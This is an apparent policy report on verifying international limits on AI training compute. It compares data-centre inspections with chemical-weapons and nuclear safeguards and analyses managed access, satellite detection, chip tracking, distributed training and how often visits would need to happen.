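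The rules depend on how dangerous the chemicals are. A plant that handles certain direct ingredients of chemical weapons gets 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days. A plant that makes common industrial chemicals gets five days' notice and normally a one-day visit. States can also object to particular inspectors. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW sends each government the inspectors' names, nationalities and qualifications, and the government has 30 days to say which ones it accepts.

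When a team arrives, the plant's staff have up to three hours to brief it on what the site does, its safety rules and any restrictions on access. The inspectors then tour the plant, ask questions and examine records as their mandate allows. For the more sensitive plants, the government and the OPCW sign a facility agreement beforehand, which can settle details such as who takes photographs.

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information ("Confidentiality Annex")* covers the conduct of OPCW staff, the protection of sensitive installations during inspections and the procedure after a breach. It is as legally binding as the main articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on a US government site. A standing Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between states and the OPCW, and it was still meeting in October 2025 (*Twenty Seventh Annual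 Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025).

The most detailed rules on managed access are for challenge inspections, the treaty's form of suspect-site inspection. Under OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays and equipment
- log off computers
- restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present
- ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all
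- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. This duty distinguishes managed access from a refusal. For example, a host that won't open a room might let inspectors test the air from its ventilation duct. However, no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century, so the rules have been tested only in practice exercises.

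OPCW inspectors can also use "blinded" instruments. These analyse a sample, compare the result with a restricted database and report only whether a chemical relevant to the treaty is present, so the company does not have to reveal what else is in its product. But the instrument can't identify a weapon missing from its database. In 2002 the database still lacked data for most members of the chemical families on the treaty's lists, and specialists considered this a serious gap.

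Secrecy has weakened these inspections in other ways. By October 2002 inspectors had recorded eight cases in which they could not enter parts of a site they wanted to check, and five in which they could not see necessary records, although the OPCW and the governments later resolved all of them. Some governments gave inspectors less information than the companies had already published in brochures and on their websites. American law forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis, so they could not have an independent foreign laboratory check a suspicious result from an American plant.

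Still, the system has kept working, and the chemical industry did not fight it as the drug companies fought the biological protocol. American chemical manufacturers had helped to shape the rules and supported ratification. Chemical inspectors also had an easier task because they could look for particular chemicals, whereas a biological plant can use the same tanks and microbes for vaccines or weapons. Visitors checking a limit on computation would likewise have something specific to look for, provided they ask only about the limit.

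### The screens at Resende

Brazil's uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, uses centrifuges that the Brazilian navy developed. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms, which reactors need, partly separate from the heavier ones. Brazil wanted uranium with less than 5 per cent of the lighter atoms for power stations, but similar machines can enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

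In 2004, Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant that had not yet begun operating, and put panels around them. It said the design was commercially valuable and better than foreign ones. Some outside experts suspected Brazil was hiding how much it had copied from a European company. Reassuring neighbouring Argentina was less of a problem, because the two countries' joint inspectorate had already found ways to inspect a smaller navy plant despite its screens.

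Brazil and the IAEA reached a settlement late that year. The centrifuges would stay covered, but inspectors could see the surrounding pipes and valves, and could weigh and sample the uranium entering and leaving. They needed to see the pipes because an extra one could have carried undeclared uranium into or out of the centrifuges.

The inspectors could then check the plant's accounts without seeing how it worked. If F kilograms of uranium go in, the amount of enriched product P should be

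P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

where f, p and w are the percentages of the lighter uranium in the feed, the product and the waste. For 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, a product at 4 per cent and waste at 0.3 per cent, the plant should produce 111 kilograms of product and 889 of waste. If the containers hold noticeably less, some uranium has gone elsewhere or is still inside the machines.

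Under the settlement, inspectors could not measure each centrifuge's performance, so they had less basis for calculating how quickly Brazil could make weapons material if it ever expelled them. They also could not determine where the centrifuge design came from. The IAEA could accept these gaps because its main task was to establish that nobody was diverting uranium.

Visitors to a data centre could use the same approach by leaving the servers closed and measuring the electricity and data that pass in and out. But stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in a plant's accounts, while a host can copy a set of weights and still have the original. Two jobs that use the same electricity may also perform very different amounts of computation. A data centre's boundary therefore needs closer monitoring than Resende's, with a tap on every outside cable and someone checking what people carry out.

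### Shielding a data centre

A host needs time to protect its secrets before visitors arrive, and it can use the same time to hide a violation. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes a delayed visit in Syria. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the new Syrian authorities to keep them in place, but security problems delayed the visit until 27 January 2026. The inspectors then learned that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Syria opened an investigation, and the removal may have been a blunder, but the inspectors still lost the evidence.

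A data centre could prepare for a visit faster if its staff rehearsed covering screens and clearing whiteboards, and if the agreement listed everything they may cover. Chips would have to stay in place from the moment the visitors announced themselves.

A host could hang sheets over network switches, cable trays and other customers' cages, leaving only the serial numbers of the selected servers visible. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe has a similar rule for armoured vehicles that resemble troop carriers. Its *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* allows the host to shroud sensitive equipment, but inspectors may have the hatches opened and look in from outside to check that the vehicle can't carry an infantry squad. In a data centre, covering the network would hide evidence of whether the chips could work together on a large training run. Covers might also hide extra chips.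 Visitors could detect some of these by measuring heat, since a rack with 32 modern AI chips gives off roughly 40 kilowatts at full load, much more than a rack of storage drives, but they would miss any chips the host had switched off.

Host and visitors could mark a route on the floor plan that avoids the security control room and any halls used by sensitive customers. The visitors would learn less about how to break in, but they would see nothing off the route, and the host would know exactly which areas to clear of anything it wanted to hide. To make hiding things harder, the two sides could agree on six routes and roll a die when the visitors arrive, so that the host would have to prepare all six.

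Checking a random sample of servers protects secrets as well as saving time. To check for a 5 per cent discrepancy, visitors need to inspect only 59 of the 12,500 servers at the example site, or less than half a per cent. However, they could miss something unexpected elsewhere, such as a storeroom full of undeclared chips, so they could sample rooms too. If a building has 40 closed rooms and the visitors open ten at random, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding the one room that contains hidden chips. Four such visits, each with a new draw, would raise that to about 68 per cent, as long as the host could not move the chips between visits.

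Visitors won't trust a power meter that the host supplies, and the host won't want a rival's electronics next to its servers. Random selection could address both concerns. The visitors bring ten identical meters, the host picks nine at random to take apart, and the visitors use the tenth. If the visitors have rigged one meter, the chance that it is the one used is one in ten. If they have rigged more, the host is certain to dismantle at least one of them. The host must still be able to recognise tampering, which is realistic for a simple meter but not for an advanced processor. The meter would stay with the host, because it might have recorded more than it displayed. The visitors would leave with only the agreed readings and could not re-examine the raw data at home.

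**Inspectors could use instruments that report only yes or no.** Starting in 2007, British and Norwegian government scientists jointly developed a detector for disarmament inspections. It measures an object's radiation but shows only whether the object passes an agreed test. An AI version might report whether a site had stayed under a compute threshold, without giving the total. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a proposal for a much simpler check, which tests whether chips are busy by sending cryptographic challenges to some chosen at random. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, so a late answer doesn't show whether the chip was training a forbidden model or serving customers.

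Yes-or-no answers also remove the early warning that a number would give, since a site at 99 per cent of its limit would pass just like an idle one. The host would need to fix the questions in advance, because visitors who could choose a new threshold each time could halve the range of possible totals with every answer. Ten answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

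Neutral inspectors could see everything they needed and tell the two governments only whether the host had complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that this in principle avoids the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. But both sides have to trust the inspectors to report violations and keep secrets, and the CIA's reported use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a host might not. The governments would also receive a verdict instead of their own people's observations, and might be reluctant to act on it in a crisis. The people best able to recognise a disguised training run are those who have worked on large ones, and they would also recognise a valuable training method. Many of them would expect to work for an AI developer again, so an agreement might have to bar inspectors from working for the host's competitors for a year or two after a visit.

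Protecting secrets also takes time. In a disarmament exercise in April 2022, the host team let at most three inspectors work on certain tests at once, and the second day's programme took more work than the inspectors had expected.

None of these measures is enough when the visitors need to rerun part of a training run, because a computer has to process the host's weights and data. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre for this purpose. Both sides would inspect the building, hardware and software before any secrets arrived. The host would then load its files in encrypted form, the computers would run the agreed test, and only the result would come out. If a test failed, the visitors could not look through the files to find out why, so they would depend on the host's explanation or on further tests that both sides accepted. The host would also have to put its most valuable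 file in a building that it did not fully control.

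## What would visits to declared sites miss, and how much should a clean visit reassure?

Inspectors can do everything right at declared sites and still miss a violation elsewhere. This happened in Iraq in the 1980s and led the IAEA to widen its inspection rights.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to make nuclear weapons, and had accepted IAEA inspections. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied as reactor fuel. They compared the fuel with Iraq's records and found it in place.

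After Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich its own uranium. Much of the early research took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. Iraq then built a large plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for calutrons, which use huge electromagnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The United States had largely given up this method after the Second World War because it wasted so much electricity, and foreign intelligence agencies did not recognise the plant's purpose.

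The inspectors' findings in Iraq were accurate. When they visited in late 1990, all the reactor fuel was still there, even though Iraq was secretly planning to turn it into a bomb. But the International Atomic Energy Agency checked declared material at declared sites, and most of Iraq's weapons programme was elsewhere.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council required it to admit inspectors to undeclared sites. A team visited Tarmiya in May but could not work out what the plant was for. A defector told American officials about Iraq's calutrons, machines for enriching uranium, and in late June inspectors near Falluja photographed a convoy of lorries carrying them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme less than two weeks later.

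On paper, the IAEA already had a right to "special inspections" at undeclared places, which its board confirmed in 1992. A year later the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea, partly because of American satellite pictures. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that about 140 states have since brought into force. States that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can take swabs to test for traces of undeclared work, and they can usually get into a building on 24 hours' notice. If they are already at the site, as they were during visits to Tuwaitha, the notice can be as short as two hours.

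### Computing outside the declared sites

An AI developer or government could also follow the rules at its declared sites and train a forbidden model elsewhere. The simplest way would be to use an undeclared data centre, either newly built or inside an existing industrial building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters use enough electricity to disguise a large data centre. Wasil and colleagues mention building underground, placing chips inside a power plant, and pumping waste heat into a large body of water as ways to hide one.

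A host could also rent computing abroad. Suppose a company rents 10,000 chips in a third country for 90 days. It would pay about $54 million, assuming a price of $2.50 per chip-hour, and could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips would not appear in the host's declaration, because the host doesn't own them, and the host could not admit visitors to someone else's building. If the order came through a shell company, the building's owner might not know who the customer really was.

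An agreement could close part of this gap by counting rented computing as the renter's own and requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Two include identity checks by computing providers, and one restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

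The host could also divide one training run among many smaller sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. Companies already link their data centres. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4.5 across several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first. Sites that large would be hard to hide, so a run spread over sites too small to attract attention is more worrying for verification.

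### How large a model can scattered chips train?

Spreading a training run over the internet is difficult because the chips ordinarily exchange their adjustments to the model after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

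Researchers have reduced the traffic between sites in two main ways. Each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before synchronizing with the others, and then send only the most important adjustments in a rough, compressed form. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, sites trained alone for up to 500 steps at a time with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

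These methods have now produced fairly large models. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers that strangers contributed over the internet. Each participant was expected to have at least eight high-end NVIDIA chips. Compression cut the data they exchanged by a factor of more than 146, and participants could join or leave at any time. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token:

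6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

On standard tests, the model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called their run the largest of its kind. It would still have needed about 20 times more compute to reach 10^25 FLOP and 200 times more to reach 10^26.

Other runs use much less powerful equipment. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The 330 contributing machines mostly used consumer graphics cards and were linked over the internet, and contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a conventional cluster would have. By the same formula, the run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is tiny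 by current standards. But no participant held the whole model, so a visitor who found one of the machines would have seen only part of it.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubted they would, mainly because volunteers are unlikely to supply enough chips. At its peak rate, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

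A state trying to evade an agreement, however, could buy its own chips and connect its sites with good fibre instead of depending on volunteers. Suppose it divides 20,000 chips among eight sites of 2,500 each. At 40 per cent utilisation, 20,000 chips at a single site would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. With the 1.5-fold loss, the eight sites would need about seven months to train an equally good model. Nobody has publicly reported such a run, and the loss might be greater for a very large model. Even so, the internet runs suggest that the state could manage the networking and would find it harder to obtain 20,000 chips unnoticed.

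### What satellites show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what an analyst could learn about two known sites from ordinary optical images, many of them free. One site was under construction at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, and the other was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee.

At Ajman, the analyst compared images from May 2024 to November 2025 with announcements by Khazna, the company building the site. Khazna said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed parts of the foundations still missing. The steel did not seem to be nearing completion until August, though Khazna may have meant something different by completion.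 Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

At Memphis, the analyst identified the parts of a working site, including three electrical substations, gas turbines, backup generators, cooling towers and chillers. Epoch AI had used the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300 megawatts. Images also helped check whether the company was keeping to its turbine permits. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, although according to the Federation of American Scientists the company had permits for only 15. A satellite image from October showed 12.

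Both sites were already known, which made the work much easier. According to the Federation's study, optical images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look like any other big building. Optical images cannot show the chips, and they reveal little about activity at a finished site. Images taken before the roof goes on sometimes show the foundations for rows of racks. Thermal images might add evidence of activity, and in March 2026 a commercial company launched a satellite that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across.

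Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 chips like the H100. A building of 2,000 square metres can hold that many chips, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that hardly any other building of its size has. The smaller the site, the more ordinary it looks, as the table shows. The table uses their estimate of one kilowatt per chip, and its training times assume 40 per cent utilisation.

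| Chips at the site | Power | What an overhead image might show | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large halls, substations and rows of cooling equipment | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A small building with unusually heavy cooling | 1 month | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 9½ months | 8 years |
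| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 79 years |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single piece of open research, an image classifier by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. If a country has 100,000 large buildings and a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, analysts get 1,000 false leads. These figures also don't account for deliberate hiding. If a state is trying to conceal a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they expect one near the upper end to be difficult to hide.

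Epoch AI runs the most ambitious public search, which combines satellite images with building permits. *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. In November it estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Much of the other 56 per cent of world capacity probably sits in ordinary commercial sites that nobody has catalogued yet, and anyone searching for a secret site would have to distinguish it from all of those.

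### Chip sales, electricity and whistleblowers

Investigators can also track chips, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make chips and partly because distributed training lets many small sites do the work of one large site. Tracking would probably reveal secret government projects too, since even classified programmes are likely to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

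The existing records have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which 15.7 million could be traced to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is 5 per cent of the total and enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Smugglers and shell companies can hide where chips end up, and when a country makes its own chips, as China does with Huawei's, there are no customs records of them.

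If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, the hidden stock could not grow, and investigators would mainly have to find chips sold before the agreement began.

Electricity is harder to do without, and a site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. Governments may be more willing to share electricity data than other intelligence, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. Grid records can miss a site that generates its own power, as Colossus partly does with its gas turbines. A hostile government would also control the records, so a rival might have to steal them or rely on its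 own measurements.

A whistleblower can reveal what satellites can't, such as the purpose of a hidden site. Wasil and colleagues suggest financial rewards, legal protection and anonymous ways to report. They cite a US financial regulator that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

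The more people know the secret, the more likely it is to be exposed. If each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 insiders has an 87 per cent chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 has an 18 per cent chance. A government could reduce this risk by keeping the team small, choosing loyal people or cutting off their contact with outsiders. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say such measures make their effectiveness unclear. Regular private interviews would at least give employees a chance to speak without seeking out an inspector.

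### Suspect-site inspections

Each of these sources would produce many false leads, but together they could shorten the list of suspect sites. A warehouse with unusually large chillers might be a cold store. If it also draws a constant 12 megawatts, and a company with no known business has ordered several thousand AI chips for delivery nearby, it would be worth a visit. The IAEA already uses satellite images to plan inspections in this way.

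A short list of candidate sites matters because agreements usually limit the number of inspections. With three inspections a year and 30 equally likely candidates, visitors would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching the one real site in a given year. If better evidence cut the list to six, the chance would be 50 per cent.

Once inside, visitors could quickly recognise a large data centre by its servers, racks and cooling equipment, so the host could keep nearly everything else covered. Smaller sites are harder to check, since a lorry could remove a container of 100 chips before the visitors arrived. Inspectors might therefore need the right to search an area instead of one address. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspected explosion.

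Hosts have several reasons to resist inspections. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to see them as an intrusion on privacy and sovereignty, especially when relations are tense. A suspected building may also contain something secret that has nothing to do with AI, such as a military command post, and a rival could invent a suspicion to look inside. Private owners also have rights. For example, American law on chemical weapons inspections requires a warrant if the owner does not consent.

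The side requesting the inspection also takes risks. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, which could expose an informant, and it will be embarrassed if the building turns out to be a refrigerated warehouse. These risks may help explain why challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention went unused for so long.

A host's refusal to cooperate is ambiguous, because honest hosts also have secrets to protect. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so that the other parties could respond without first proving what was in the building. This would discourage stalling, but it would probably make states more cautious about signing.

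### How much a clean visit changes the odds

Visiting every declared site and finding nothing wrong makes it less likely that the host is cheating. How much less likely depends on how suspicious the visitors were to begin with, how good the inspection was, and whether a violation would have been at one of the sites they visited.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hosts, 200 are violating the agreement, 100 at sites that visitors inspect and 100 elsewhere. The inspections catch 95 of the first 100 and none of the others. The 905 hosts that pass therefore include 105 violators and all 800 honest hosts, so a clean visit lowers the chance that a host is a violator from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent.

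As a formula:

chance of violation after a clean visit = p(1 − sd) / [p(1 − sd) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability, as estimated before the visit, that the host is in violation, s is the share of possible violations that would be at visited sites, and d is the chance of detecting a violation there. The formula assumes that honest hosts always pass. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real country or company.

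In the next table, p stays at 20 per cent and d at 95 per cent, while s varies. The third column shows the lowest figure that could result from any number of clean visits to the same sites. The last column assumes that other methods, such as satellites and suspect-site inspections, have a 50 per cent chance of finding a violation elsewhere and have found nothing.

| Share of possible violations at visited sites | After one clean visit | Limit for repeated visits to the same sites | After one clean visit, with other methods also finding nothing |
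|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 12% | 11% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 10% |

In the middle case, raising the inspections' detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent would lower the remaining chance of a violation by only half a percentage point, because 100 of the 105 violators that passed were never at a visited site. A mediocre search of the rest of the country would help much more, lowering the chance from 12 to 6.4 per cent.

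The host can influence s. Once it knows which sites the visitors will inspect, it has a good reason to cheat elsewhere, so if s was 90 per cent before the agreement, it might be far lower afterwards. The visits would still help, because cheating elsewhere is slower and more expensive. The eight-site run would take 50 per cent longer than a run at one site and would need undeclared chips. Some hosts might therefore decide not to cheat, which would lower p.

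### Do staged visits create false confidence?

Critics object that a visit can reassure people more than the evidence justifies. Suppose the host chooses the route and the date, and an inspection has only a 10 per cent chance of catching a violation at a visited site. In the middle case, a clean visit would then lower the chance of a violation only from 20 per cent to about 19. Visitors who believed their inspection had a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation there would report 12 per cent. Officials and journalists might report only that the site had passed.

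The Krasnoyarsk visit shows that even well-informed visitors can make this mistake. A clean record can also help a cheat. Iraq could point to years of successful inspections while it was building calutrons. If governments responded to good reports by cutting their intelligence work, they could be less likely to catch a violation than if nobody had visited.

A host's willingness to admit visitors can itself be evidence of compliance, if violators have more reason than honest hosts to refuse. Suppose the chance of a violation is 20 per cent, and every honest host would admit visitors but only half of violators would. A host's agreement would then lower that chance to 11 per cent before anyone inspected a server. But a host whose forbidden work is elsewhere risks little by opening its declared sites, as Iraq did for years. Agreeing to suspect-site inspections is much stronger evidence.

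Visits also produce working contacts, as the Joint Verification Experiment did. An engineer who has spent a week in the other side's data centre knows whom to call about a strange power reading or a missing shipment of chips, and may be able to judge whether the explanation is plausible. This benefit doesn't depend on finding every hidden site, and even a staged visit can provide some of it.

These replies justify holding visits, but not treating a clean one as proof of compliance. The visiting side could reduce the danger by also reporting what it did not see. A useful report would include who chose the route, how many servers the visitors opened and which suspected sites remained closed to them, so that readers could judge how likely the visit was to have found a violation.

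## Can visits keep up with the pace of AI development?

A visit report starts to go out of date as soon as the visit ends, but some findings stay accurate much longer than others. Land, buildings and power lines change slowly. The first phase of the Emirati site in Ajman, for example, will have taken about two years to build if it opens on schedule. A visitor who saw bare foundations there could be fairly sure that nobody would be training a large model in the building a few months later. Power equipment on a working site can change faster. The number of gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site fell by about two-thirds in six months.

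A chip count can be out of date within months, because a host can fill an empty hall or replace old servers as fast as suppliers deliver new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, would require each party to list its chip clusters within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. Each party would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction. The list could be three months old, but visitors could use the notices to see what had moved since.

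A facility can switch its chips to different work within a day. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimated that only a few companies could carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. It listed GPT-5, Gemini 2, Claude 4 and Llama 4 as examples of future models. By October 2026, all four developers had moved on to newer generations, and upgraded models now often appear weeks or months apart. A visitor's record of which model the host was training may therefore soon be out of date.

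### How much fits between two visits

The 100,000-chip site in the earlier examples needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. Quarterly visits leave gaps of about 91 days, so the host could complete three such runs between visits. If the visitors come on a random day each quarter, they have roughly a one in three chance of being there during a given run. To be sure of being there during every run, they would have to come at least every 29 days, or 13 times a year.

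Better algorithms shorten these runs. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation, and according to the MIRI draft the amount needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If the factor is g, then after t years the site needs

days = 29 / g^t

to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. With threefold progress, that is under ten days after one year. The other rates in the table are there to show how much the answer depends on this figure.

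| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Days needed after one year | Days needed after two years | Runs that fit between quarterly visits after one year | Visits a year needed to overlap with every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 29 | 3 | 13 |
| 2-fold | 14 | 7 | 6 | 26 |
| 3-fold | 9.6 | 3.2 | 9 | 38 |
| 5-fold | 5.8 | 1.2 | 15 | 64 |
| 10-fold | 2.9 | 0.3 | 31 | 127 |

A thorough visit to this site might last a week. With threefold progress, visitors would be on site for about 38 weeks a year. With fivefold progress, each team would arrive before the previous one had finished counting.

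Progress can also be uneven. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of average progress. A similar discovery would cut the 29 days to four, possibly without the visitors knowing.

Visitors who are in the building during a training run may not notice it, because training looks much like serving customers. If network taps and power meters were in place, visitors could read the records at their next visit and would not need to be there during the run. But they might still find out too late. If the host started a run the day after a visit, the run would finish two months before the next visit, and the host could copy the weights elsewhere in that time.

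How often visitors need to come also depends on how much training compute is allowed. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the example site could reach that limit in about seven hours. No realistic schedule of visits could catch a run that short, which is why the draft calls for continuous monitoring.

### How compute thresholds lose their meaning

If a threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP while algorithms improve, the models below it become more capable every year. People disagree about whether to raise or lower it, partly because they want it for different purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a threshold that rises over time, so that it applies only to the few largest models and everyone else is exempt from the paperwork. A threshold meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would have to fall as algorithms improve.

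A falling limit would steadily extend the visitors' work to smaller sites. The MIRI draft exempts clusters with computing capacity up to that of 16 H100 chips. The exemption would have to shrink to about five chips after a year of threefold progress, and to about two after another such year, to give the same protection. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would matter, and the draft expresses doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. It also proposes restricting research on training methods, partly to slow this trend.

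Capability can also come from work that a threshold counts poorly or not at all. One example is reinforcement learning after the initial training, in which the model attempts many problems, such as programming tasks with automatic tests, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful approaches more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers' queries. Scher and Thiergart warn that training could come to consist mostly of generating data in this way, with only a small share spent on changing the weights.

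Visitors looking at cables and power readings might mistake a hall running reinforcement learning for one that serves customers. Network taps could help, because chips that produce huge amounts of text but send hardly any of it out of the building are probably not serving customers. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, and would limit further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them.

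A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, or by generating several answers and picking the best. This is inference, so a limit on training compute doesn't cover it. If the host uses 100 times as much computation on each answer, the site can answer only a hundredth as many questions, but visitors see the same chips running just as hard. They can still establish the number of chips, which limits how much of this work the host can do at once.

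According to the MIRI draft, checking that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards a more powerful successor. The draft said in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved considerably since then, so that assessment is now less reassuring.

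Copying a stronger model's outputs is the hardest of these to notice. A developer asks the stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If it trains a model with 70 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of answers, the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP

The example site could do this in under two minutes, and 16 H100 chips could do it in about three days. The copier could therefore use a site that no one had agreed to inspect. Visitors walking through the stronger model's data centre would not notice the copying, because the questions would arrive like any other customer's, though the company that runs the centre might spot an unusual account.

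As AI develops, a limit on the number of chips remains more effective than a limit on training compute, because reinforcement learning and heavier inference both need chips that visitors can count. However, a chip limit offers little protection against copying.

### Watching between visits

Short-notice visits give a host less time to hide evidence, and they need no new equipment. The MIRI draft would give a party 24 hours to open a suspected site, during which inspectors could watch the building and search people and vehicles as they left. Each party would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. A host partway through a 29-day run would have to abandon it or try to disguise it, but the example site needs only seven hours for 10^24 FLOP, so it could finish a run of that size before inspectors entered. Frequent surprise visits also interrupt the host's work and give it less time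 to protect its secrets.

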